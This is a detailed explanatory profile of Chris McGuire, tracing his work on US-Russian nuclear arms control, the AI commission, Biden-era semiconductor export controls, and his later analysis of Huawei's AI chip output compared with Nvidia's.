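# Chris McGuire: a career from nuclear arms control to technology export controls

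## Who is Chris McGuire, and what did he do before the White House?

Chris McGuire is an American specialist in technology policy toward China. He worked for the US government for about ten years, first on nuclear arms control with Russia and later on artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors. He helped run China technology policy at the White House from 2022 to 2024. Since late 2025 he has been a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private research organisation, where he argues for strict limits on selling AI chips to China.

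In government, McGuire was a career civil servant, an official who stays on when the president changes. He moved between agencies on details, which are temporary postings during which the home agency still employs the official. His most important detail took him from the State Department to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body whose staff coordinates foreign and security policy across agencies.

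He later worked on export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Some cover a whole country, while others cover particular foreign organisations that the Commerce Department puts on its Entity List. The first Trump administration mostly used the Entity List when it began restricting exports of chip technology to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and it added Huawei among other firms.

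His official biography, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*, has the fullest list of his posts, but it gives years only for his time at the National Security Council. The other dates below come from his interviews and from documents that mention him, so several are approximate.

| Post | Date |
|---|---|
| McKinsey & Company, New York | About two years, before government |
| State Department, US-Russian nuclear arms control | From 2015 or 2016 |
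| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | By March 2021 |
| Special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | No public date |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | By mid-2021 |
| National Security Council | 2022 to 2024 |
| State Department again | Early 2025 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | By November 2025 |

The last date is more certain than most. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), a hearing notice of November 13, lists his title at the Council eleven days before the Council announced his arrival.

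### From consulting to the State Department

McGuire has a bachelor's degree from Pomona College in California and a master's in public policy from Harvard Kennedy School. The Council on Foreign Relations gives no graduation years and does not say whether he worked at McKinsey, the management consultancy, before or after Harvard, but he almost certainly worked there first. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire said he had been in graduate school ten years earlier, and the host, Jordan Schneider, said he had spent two years at McKinsey. According to the Council's announcement of his appointment, *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies*, he served under three presidents and four administrations, which is possible only if he joined the government before Barack Obama left office in January 2017. That leaves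 too little time for two years at McKinsey between Harvard and government.

McGuire told Schneider that his interest in nuclear weapons went back to his grandfather, a paediatric haematologist who lived in Hiroshima from 1947 to 1949 and studied the bomb's effects on children for the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission. By his account, his grandfather wrote some of the first papers linking radiation exposure with leukaemia, and the two talked about that work while McGuire was growing up.

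McGuire said that when he left the private sector, he asked himself what he cared about, decided it was nuclear strategy, and went to the State Department to work on it. The Council, his employer, describes him as the department's lead subject matter expert on US-Russian nuclear weapons and arms control policy. Pranay Vaddi, a former colleague who was senior director for arms control at the NSC, gave that description some support in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 conversation, when he said that he and McGuire had probably both spent more time on nuclear weapons than on AI.

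### The two treaties

McGuire's portfolio covered two agreements with Moscow. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the older one, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. The ban removed the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Europe and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO had deployed in response.

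New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in 2010, covered the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty did not. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it let each side check the other through inspections and data exchanges. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, said in Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Matthew Bunn* that Donald Trump did not want to extend an Obama-era treaty in his first term and started too late on a replacement. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years in 2021, Bunn said, but Russia then cut off the inspections and data exchanges during the war in Ukraine. New START expired on February 5, 2026. The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva that the United States was now free to expand its forces if the president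 chose to, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START*.

Neither treaty remains in force. Vaddi joked to McGuire that the two of them had "utterly failed" in their previous jobs. McGuire's own role in New START is hard to establish. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, his Council colleague Sebastian Mallaby suggested that he had negotiated with Russia. McGuire agreed, but neither of them said which talks he had attended.

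### How the United States left the INF Treaty

There is much more information on the INF Treaty, largely because Christopher Ford has written about it. Ford ran the NSC directorate responsible for arms control in 2017 and was an assistant secretary of state when the United States withdrew. He was a political appointee and strongly supports the withdrawal, but his chronology is the most detailed from inside the government.

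Russia first tested an illegal ground-launched cruise missile in 2008, and the Obama administration began raising the matter with Moscow in May 2013, according to Ford's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025). Washington made the accusation public in July 2014, according to another Ford essay, *Leveraging Strength into Peace* (New Paradigms Forum). By the time Trump took office, Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

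The new administration first tried to give Russia a reason to return to compliance. It told the Pentagon to start research on conventionally armed missiles in the banned range but to stop short of flight tests, which kept the work within the treaty. Ford explained the policy to the Russian ambassador on November 6, 2017, and three weeks later he made public the Russian missile's designation, 9M729. Russian officials, who had denied that any new missile existed, then admitted to this one but maintained that its range was too short to break the treaty.

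Shortly before Christmas, the Commerce Department added the two Russian design bureaus responsible for the missile to the Entity List as part of a dispute over nuclear arms. McGuire's later colleagues would use the same list against Chinese chip firms, though nothing public connects him with the Russian listing.

Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. American diplomats then had to persuade the allies, which Ford recalls was slow. The British were the first to agree that Russia was in violation, because Washington could show them all the intelligence. The French and Germans held out, partly because they had seen less of it and partly because they did not want a treaty to collapse. On December 4, 2018, NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation. On February 1, 2019, the White House suspended American obligations and began the formal withdrawal, which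 required six months' notice. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019 (Ford puts it in September).

McGuire addressed this in one sentence of the ChinaTalk interview, saying that he "oversaw the INF withdrawal when we discovered the Russians were cheating in 2018-2019". Read literally, this puts the discovery years too late, because the public accusation came in July 2014, before he joined the government. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant the years to refer to the withdrawal, which they fit.

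The claim that McGuire "oversaw" the treaty withdrawal is harder to check. The decision was the president's, and Ford does not mention McGuire, although senior officials rarely name their staff in such accounts. McGuire said his job at the time was to explain to the secretary of state and other senior officials how highly technical measures worked and why they mattered. That sounds as if he handled the day-to-day work on the withdrawal, which is a responsible position but well short of being in charge.

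Whether the withdrawal was wise is a separate dispute. In January 2019, shortly before the deadline, Russia offered to display the 9M729 to American inspectors. Former officials and arms control advocates criticised the administration for not taking up the offer. One of them was Alexandra Bell, a former senior State Department official who worked at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. She told *The Guardian* that the United States had spent years trying to get anything out of Russia on the missile, and that an exhibition was "not enough, but it is something". She thought it foolish not to build on it. The Center republished her comments in *US to begin nuclear treaty pullout next month* (2019).

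The State Department answered at the time that looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly, which was the point in dispute. Ford's reply to the critics is broader and does not address the offer to exhibit the missile. In New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*, he contends that much of the Western arms control community lost sight of security in the INF debate and cared more about the symbolism of having a treaty. His chronology is a better argument, since it shows that Russia denied for years that the missile existed and admitted it only after the United States published its name. Bell and the administration agreed that the exhibition would prove little, but disagreed about whether a small, late concession was the start of a larger one or a way to buy time while deployment continued. The talks ended before this became clear.

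### Leaving nuclear policy

McGuire says he came to see nuclear weapons as "last century's strategic competition". He expected the next century's arms races to be in AI and other new technologies, so he set out to change fields. Another reason, he told Mallaby, was that emerging technology offered the kind of room for new thinking that nuclear strategy had offered between the 1950s and the 1980s. He also thought his training would carry over, because explaining a technical measure to a secretary of state is much the same task whether it concerns missile ranges or processors.

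He gave these reasons after his choice had worked out well, but the timing at least fits them. One of his two treaties ended in August 2019, and by March 2021 he was on the staff of a commission on AI.

McGuire still takes an interest in nuclear weapons. He told Vaddi that he was "profoundly worried" about missile submarines, which are valuable because they are impossible to find. He thought better sensors, combined with AI that can pick out a faint signal from noise, could expose them, and he would not bet on them staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi took the risk seriously but did not think it was imminent.

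The State Department did little to help employees change fields. As McGuire describes its civil service, the default is to become the expert on one subject and stay in the same job for twenty years. He avoided this by repeatedly finding details, or temporary assignments, outside the department. He told ChinaTalk that he had pushed the limits of how long an employee could be away, which became a joke among colleagues and annoyed the personnel office. He could do this because the people he was detailed to wanted to keep him. He advised younger officials that an administrator's objection counts for little if the national security advisor wants them to stay.

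The Council does not say which of McGuire's posts were details. His time at the Defense Department as special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, may have been one. It is the least documented part of his career. The Council does not say when he held the post, which chairman he served or what he worked on.

### The AI commission

Congress created the temporary National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which published its final report in March 2021.

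The commission recommended that the United States aim to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking by funding factories and research at home and controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. It wanted Washington to agree with the Netherlands and Japan to refuse, by default, licences to ship China the most capable lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government had already agreed, at the Trump administration's urging, to withhold the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The recommendation also covered the best of the older deep ultraviolet machines, which still pattern most layers of every modern chip. The Biden White House later replaced the two-generation target with a more ambitious one.

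In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) listed the commission among the places where he had helped develop export control policy. It is unclear how much of the commission's chip advice was his. The Council gives his title there as director for research and analysis, but the commission's own record suggests a more modest role than running its research. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Staff List* includes "Christopher McGuire" among 29 people under Research and Analysis, none of them with a job title. Another of the 29, Justin Lynch, was "a Director of Research and Analysis" there in November 2020, according to *Justin Lynch*, a profile by the professional association USGIF. At least two people therefore held the title, and McGuire was not the sole head of research.

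The commission's final report also connected his old field with his new one by recommending that AI be kept out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire is particular about the wording because people often misstate it as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control. He thinks only the decision to fire has to stay with the president, and that a broader ban would be a serious mistake because AI could greatly improve early warning.

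He says that in mid-2021, when he was already at the White House, he suggested that the government adopt this as official policy. By his account, Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would hand that decision to a machine. The commitment to keep "a human in the loop" went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. McGuire says the drafters let it through because they had more important things to deal with. Vaddi, who was also in the administration, confirmed that McGuire had been involved in the review.

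## What did he do in the Biden White House?

McGuire joined the White House in 2021 as a senior adviser in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff, and moved to the NSC in 2022. In the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Mallaby, he said he had the China technology portfolio throughout the Biden administration and later helped cover a directorate that dealt with semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The move may have mattered less than it sounds, because the two staffs overlapped. Jason Matheny held senior posts in both at once, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024).

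McGuire's only documented NSC title is deputy senior director for technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra was the senior director in September 2022, when he spoke under that title at an event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). McGuire told Mallaby that he spent almost three years at the NSC, "including as" deputy senior director, so he probably started in a lower post. The next rank down is usually director, but his Council on Foreign Relations biography lists no earlier title.

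He spent almost three years at the NSC and left in 2024, so he arrived early in 2022. He was almost certainly there while officials drafted the first country-wide chip controls, which the government issued on October 7, 2022.

### The bet on computing power

The idea behind the controls predated McGuire's NSC job. Ben Buchanan, later a White House special adviser on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he, Chhabra, McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins came to the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power, or compute, was important. Their evidence was the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Dario Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic had described this relationship mathematically in a 2020 paper.

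McGuire told Mallaby that a few of his colleagues were 100 percent convinced the trend would continue, while he thought it was a strong possibility but not guaranteed. He supported export controls because he expected them to be very worthwhile whether or not the trend continued.

He explained what the controls would achieve if AI chips turned out to matter a great deal, but not what they would achieve otherwise. Buchanan thinks the controls made sense even without a belief in very powerful AI, because the same chips help with nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, which is how the administration justified the rule. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra acknowledged that although nuclear modelling was the easiest use for people to understand in 2022, it did not happen at a scale that export controls would affect much. If he is right, the case depended mostly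 on AI, and the United States would have lost sales for little benefit if the scaling laws had failed. This weakness did not matter in the end because the scaling laws held.

The group chose chips by ruling out the other inputs to AI. In CFR's *Are We Ready?*, a podcast from late 2025, McGuire listed five inputs: hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications. He thought China had far more engineers, at least as much data and comparable algorithms, and that its companies deployed products faster. He saw hardware as the only input in which either side had a big advantage, and that advantage belonged to the United States and its allies.

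The White House also had to decide how far ahead to stay. As recently as 2021, the AI commission had recommended a lead of two generations. Chhabra argues that aiming for a fixed lead became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said that in advanced chips the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also promised a "small yard, high fence" of strict limits on a short list of technologies. He told The Wire China that China could still buy many chips for games and electronics, and that he wanted to show enough restraint to make Beijing cautious about retaliating.

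### How an American rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A traditional export control covers goods that leave the United States, so it would not cover a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on American technology, so the rule can apply to any advanced chip, even one that a Chinese company designed.

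The first Trump administration used the rule against Huawei in 2020, while trying to stop the company from spreading its 5G base stations around the world. TSMC needed American technology to make Huawei's chips, so Washington could forbid it to supply them. McGuire told Mallaby that the Biden administration used the same reasoning to keep certain types of chip from all of China, rather than all chips from one company. That is harder to evade, because a firm on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with another name, while a limit on the chip itself applies to every buyer in China.

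The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, had to define which chips were too powerful to sell. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher explain in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* that its 2022 rule measured a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second measurement mattered because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. A chip that exchanged data at less than 600 gigabytes a second remained legal to sell, regardless of its processing power.

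A ban on chips alone would have left China free to build its own with imported machines, so the same package restricted chipmaking equipment. Five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of it: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. McGuire described the American limits in his 2025 testimony:

- No one in China could buy the American tools necessary for advanced chips.
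- Factories that made advanced chips could not buy any American tools, even ordinary ones. For processors, "advanced" meant the 14- or 16-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer.
- Americans could not service equipment in those factories, and US companies stopped all maintenance there.

The ban on help from Americans covered green card holders as well as citizens and drew much of the early attention, as Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

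### Two years of repairs

Nvidia soon found a way around the chip limits by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with the data links slowed to just under the threshold. BIS took a year to stop this. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and added a measure called performance density, processing power divided by chip area. The new rules covered some chips with as little as a third of the old cut-off's processing power, since a buyer could combine many of them. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to make it harder for Chinese firms to buy through affiliates abroad, according to CSIS.

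The equipment rules also had a gap. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The technique was already known because TSMC had once used it to make 7-nanometre chips.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside an AI processor to supply it with data. A fast processor sits idle if data arrives too slowly, and BIS had paid little attention to this in its earlier rules. BIS also added about 140 companies to the Entity List. It told exporters to check whether a Chinese factory was physically connected to a restricted one, because SMIC had used an overhead track to carry silicon wafers between an advanced factory and an older one.

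The same package finally applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers had been selling machines to Chinese factories that their parent companies were not allowed to supply. The new rule covered any foreign tool that contained a chip made with American technology, which in practice meant every tool. But it exempted goods from 33 allied countries, including the two most important, Japan and the Netherlands.

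According to CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the last major rule came out on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, and dealt with the spread of AI chips around the world. McGuire said it was meant to ensure that trusted companies, not fronts for Chinese ones, ran AI data centres abroad. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. By the Council's dates, McGuire had left the NSC before the rule came out, and his role in preparing it is unclear.

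### The allies

Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to stop Dutch and Japanese sales from the beginning, but it chose to negotiate. In March 2023 the Netherlands agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan adopted its own controls. McGuire said in the CFR podcast that this was very hard for both governments, because chipmaking equipment was the European Union's largest export to China in 2024 and Japan's second largest. His host, James Lindsay, replied that Dutch and Japanese diplomats had told him they would have liked more conversation, and earlier.

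The allied rules were narrower than the American ones. They let ASML keep selling China some of the deep ultraviolet machines it needed for advanced chips, and they put few limits on maintenance. McGuire cited a congressional investigation which found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers closed to American firms. In a statement from his office, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, blames the Biden administration, which he says "naively acted on trust". That is a little unfair, since the Dutch and Japanese governments both imposed substantial controls. But American companies gave up the business before anyone had made sure that their competitors would do the same. McGuire now wants to end the exemption for any ally that does not match the US rules.

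The Council says McGuire also worked on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and on outbound investment policy, which limits American investment in sensitive technology abroad. A year after the first chip rules, Jordan Schneider wrote in the ChinaTalk issue *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* that outbound screening had been delayed and apparently narrowed a great deal.

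### How much of this was his?

The Council on Foreign Relations says McGuire "crafted and implemented" Biden's technology protection strategy, including "all" semiconductor export controls. The Council used the same verbs when it announced his appointment, but left out "all". The earlier wording is safer, though it still gives one official a lot of credit.

Buchanan's account supports part of the claim. He places McGuire among the few people who pushed for the controls from 2021, before most of Washington was paying attention to AI. But he also describes the controls as the work of several people, with a long process in which other agencies gave their views. He gives Sullivan "tremendous credit" for listening to the group while the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan wanted to be as aggressive as possible, but he accepts that Sullivan had to balance concerns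 that Buchanan did not.

Others can also claim credit for the policy. Ambrose called Sullivan "an architect" of the 2022 rules. Thomas Krueger, an NSC director for strategic trade from 2020 to 2022, counts export policy on AI and semiconductors among his accomplishments, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. BIS wrote the regulations and had to enforce them, and its head, Alan Estevez, discussed them publicly three weeks after their release in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The word "implemented" therefore fits BIS better than anyone at the NSC, because the NSC's job is to coordinate.

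McGuire was an early member of the group behind the policy and later a senior official who kept the agencies working on it. No public source links him to a particular threshold or clause. In interviews he nearly always says "we", which is probably the most accurate way to assign credit.

### The faults he admits

McGuire told ChinaTalk that the 2022 rules contained "some big fundamental errors" that took a long time to correct. He did not list them, but the link-speed test was probably one. Buchanan said he would have used performance density from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. McGuire said some of the gaps arose because technology advanced while officials were still drafting the rules. He thought such gaps were inevitable and that the government's real failure was responding slowly.

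Outsiders spotted some loopholes within days. McGuire said he and others tried to fix some of them but could not, because American companies objected or allies would not agree. He also thought Democrats were especially cautious about decisions that could reshape an industry. The administration never closed a gap in the Entity List, which did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS named each one.

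The most awkward case is the H20, which the Biden administration never controlled. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the 2023 revision, with less processing power but fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The administration's December 2024 rule stopped China from buying high-bandwidth memory separately but still let it buy the H20 with the memory attached. The Trump administration blocked the chip in April 2025 and reversed itself that July.

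McGuire has given two explanations for why the H20 was not controlled. He called it an "oversight" in his conversation with Mallaby, but had earlier told Lindsay that many officials wanted to control the chip and "it didn't happen", which implies they had not overlooked it. The earlier account is more specific and fits what he says about other loopholes, so it is more likely that he and his allies lost the argument.

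### The bargain they did not offer China

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but has since come to doubt them. He thinks the administration faced two dangers, a China with powerful AI and the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states, and had to choose which to address. His most interesting objection is that by making China the adversary, the United States lost the one partner that could have helped contain the second danger. He would have told Beijing that both countries were going to have the technology and should jointly control its spread.

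His proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave countries access to civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build weapons. The United States and China would supply AI to other countries but restrict powerful open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards, and their developers cannot switch them off after an attack.

McGuire said the administration had considered cooperating with China but rejected the idea because it thought a large American lead was achievable and much safer than managing the technology jointly. It also doubted that China would negotiate in good faith. In his view, Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He added that seeing Chinese cyber and intelligence operations against the United States from inside government made a partnership look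 hopeless. He expected that in a partnership, the United States would hand over its technology and then lose.

Mallaby accepted some of this history. China was preoccupied with its own disasters in the 1960s and never had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis from which to learn the value of restraint. But on a recent trip he had met Chinese academics and company heads who were seriously debating how to keep AI under human control. He thought Washington underestimated how varied Chinese opinion was.

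McGuire did not want to rule out talks with China. He pointed to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on these during their rivalry, because neither side wanted a stolen or rogue weapon. He thinks similar cooperation could happen on AI without selling China chips, since no government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build. For now, he said, the best open-weight models come from China, so slowing Chinese AI also slows the spread of such models.

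The coded locks are a good precedent for McGuire's side. Washington was restricting Soviet access to supercomputers during the same rivalry, so denying a country technology does not rule out working with it on safety. But Mallaby wants much more than the locks required. Two governments can each put locks on their own weapons, while limiting open-weight models would require China to restrain its companies at the same time as the United States was trying to hold them back. McGuire's other example, that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, helps him less. It shows that a rival can eventually change its position, but China joined 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and Mallaby is worried about a technology that could reach terrorists much sooner than that.

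## How did he leave government, and what has he argued since?

As a civil servant, McGuire kept his job when the presidency changed in January 2025. He spent the first months of the second Trump administration back at the State Department, still estimating how many AI chips China could make. He had left government by early October, when he spoke to ChinaTalk. No public account gives the exact date or his reasons. He told Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that he was in the Trump administration "immediately before" joining the Council, so he probably had no other job in between. The Council put him in its China Strategy Initiative to study how the United States can keep its lead in AI and semiconductors, and how export controls can help.

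McGuire has been more open about other people's departures than his own. He told ChinaTalk that the government was short of officials who understood AI, chips and quantum computing, and that "those people are leaving". He had known both good and bad civil servants, and was not defending them all. He worried that rules on fast-moving technology need constant revision and develop gaps without experts to maintain them. At a House hearing that November where he testified, witnesses warned of staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

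Although he had just left government after ten years, he still advised young people to ignore the headlines and join, because "there's no other US government to work for".

### Huawei against Nvidia

In his research, McGuire mainly argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot come close to Nvidia's output. He measures output as the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. Huawei admits that its chips are worse and plans to compensate by linking more of them together. McGuire said his analyses in government assumed that China could do this without losing any performance, so the question was how many chips it could make and how good they were.

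He judged the chips' quality from the plans that both companies published in 2025. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, came close on paper to Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only 60 percent of the H100's performance. Huawei's chips for 2026 were to have less processing power than the 910C. McGuire therefore did not expect Huawei to truly match the H100 until the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia's chip. He suspected that SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC had made most of the silicon in Huawei's earlier chips before anyone stopped it.

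His figure for Nvidia's future lead over Huawei has changed. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, and his House testimony in November implied 25 times. In December, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) put the figure at 17 times. He did not explain the change, but the cause is probably the precision of the arithmetic. AI chips run faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and Nvidia's planned chip gained more from this than Huawei's. The companies' announced specifications give a ratio of about 26 with 4-bit numbers and about 17 with 8-bit ones. McGuire noted that his December figures left out some of the benefit of low precision.

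He estimated Huawei's chip output in a central case and a deliberately generous one. Even in the generous case, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's total.

He compared only Nvidia and Huawei, using their advertised specifications. He argued that a fuller count would favour the United States, because Google's chips added about a third to Nvidia's total, while Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add at most 12 percent to Huawei's.

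He also had an explanation for why so many people believed otherwise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that China was "nanoseconds behind". McGuire called this "patently false" and blamed the government for encouraging such talk. He argued that once Washington was willing to sell chips slightly better than China's best, American companies had a reason to exaggerate the quality of China's chips.

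### The wafer calculation

In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire tried to show how far Huawei was from matching Nvidia. He assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027. Huawei would need about 200 million to match them, at 26 of its chips for each of Nvidia's. He also assumed that 30 percent of Huawei's processors would work, that 75 percent of those would survive packaging, and that AI chips would get half of the production line, with phones and other products taking the rest. He calculated that this would require 11 million silicon wafers a year, compared with 17 million for everything TSMC makes.

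McGuire's calculation leaves out the 50 percent allocation. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies, or individual pieces of silicon, of the size used in the 910C. Multiplying 80 by 0.30 and 0.75 gives 18 usable dies per wafer, and dividing 200 million by 18 gives 11.1 million wafers, which matches his answer. Applying the allocation would raise the total to 22 million. Each 910C also needs two dies, which would double the figure again.

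He made a similar slip in his more pessimistic case, with yields of 10 and 50 percent. He said this would take all of TSMC's production, but it would take 50 million wafers, about three times TSMC's production, even before allocation.

Although these slips understate his case, the target of 200 million chips overstates it, because it uses the higher performance ratio and treats every Nvidia chip as the company's best, a simplification McGuire admitted. With a ratio of 17, Huawei would need roughly 130 million chips and, by his method, 7 million wafers. That is still far out of reach. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a conservative estimate of 80,000 advanced wafers a month for SMIC in 2027, or just under a million a year.

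SemiAnalysis, however, does not think wafers are Huawei's main problem. It estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. McGuire said in the same interview that the tightest limit was high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei would run out of memory long before it needed 11 million wafers.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, made its own estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. The table compares Epoch's chip counts with McGuire's forecasts.

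| Huawei AI chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

In 2025 Huawei made twice as many chips as McGuire had thought most likely, which matched a scenario he had included only to be safe. But he was about right on computing power. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It estimates 880,000 for Huawei in 2026 and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's figure is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

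Many of Huawei's chips also depended on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, about 430,000 of the 2026 chips use memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With only the Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. McGuire underestimated Huawei's ability to get around the controls more than he underestimated Chinese manufacturing.

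His forecast about the H100 has been right so far, since Huawei's latest chip has about half the H100's processing power. His forecast for Nvidia is less certain. Epoch AI still expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027, but Nvidia's most powerful planned systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028, and the chip inside them may be weaker than Nvidia first announced. Epoch AI now expects that chip to have 9 to 18 times the performance of Huawei's Ascend 960, so McGuire's figure of 26 times looks too high.

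Comparing processing power also understates how well Huawei's chips run existing models, a task where memory speed often matters more. Based on Epoch AI's rough prices, Huawei's best chip moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's.

Huawei uses these chips together in its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site is still less than a third the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire listed as the world's largest operating data centre in December 2025.

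### What he asked Congress to do

McGuire testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about chipmaking equipment on November 20, 2025. He considers the equipment more important than the chips because China depends on it so heavily. A factory equipped entirely with Chinese machines could probably make chips only at the 90-nanometre level, which the industry reached in 2004.

McGuire told the subcommittee that the controls were working, but "not well enough". China's best chipmaking was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. But in 2024 China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best of the deep ultraviolet type. That was 70 percent of the company's worldwide total, while China had bought only 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. He made six recommendations:

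1. Ban sales to anyone in China of all tools that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that every advanced factory uses, and of other hard-to-replace tools, including all deep ultraviolet lithography machines.
2. Put every affiliate of China's main chipmakers and toolmakers on the Entity List.
3. Suspend the allies' exemption from the foreign direct product rule, following the approach Washington used to build the coalition against Russia in 2022.
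4. Require licences for foreign companies to service equipment in China's advanced factories, on the grounds that the factories probably obtained some of it illegally.
5. Ban Chinese chipmaking tools from the United States, and from any factory abroad that uses American ones.
6. Give BIS more money, technical staff and classified computer systems.

The servicing rule might have the quickest effect. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet machines running without ASML's engineers, so the rule would reduce China's existing production capacity as well as the capacity it can add.

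The first recommendation goes furthest, because many factories that make ordinary chips also use 300-millimetre wafers, so the ban would reach well beyond AI. McGuire wants this because China is forecast to make 47 percent of the world's older types of chip by 2027. But the ban is hard to reconcile with the "small yard" that Sullivan had promised, and the big toolmakers each earn about 40 percent of their revenue in China. McGuire answered the business objection in the late 2025 CFR podcast by saying that new factories elsewhere give these companies plenty of work.

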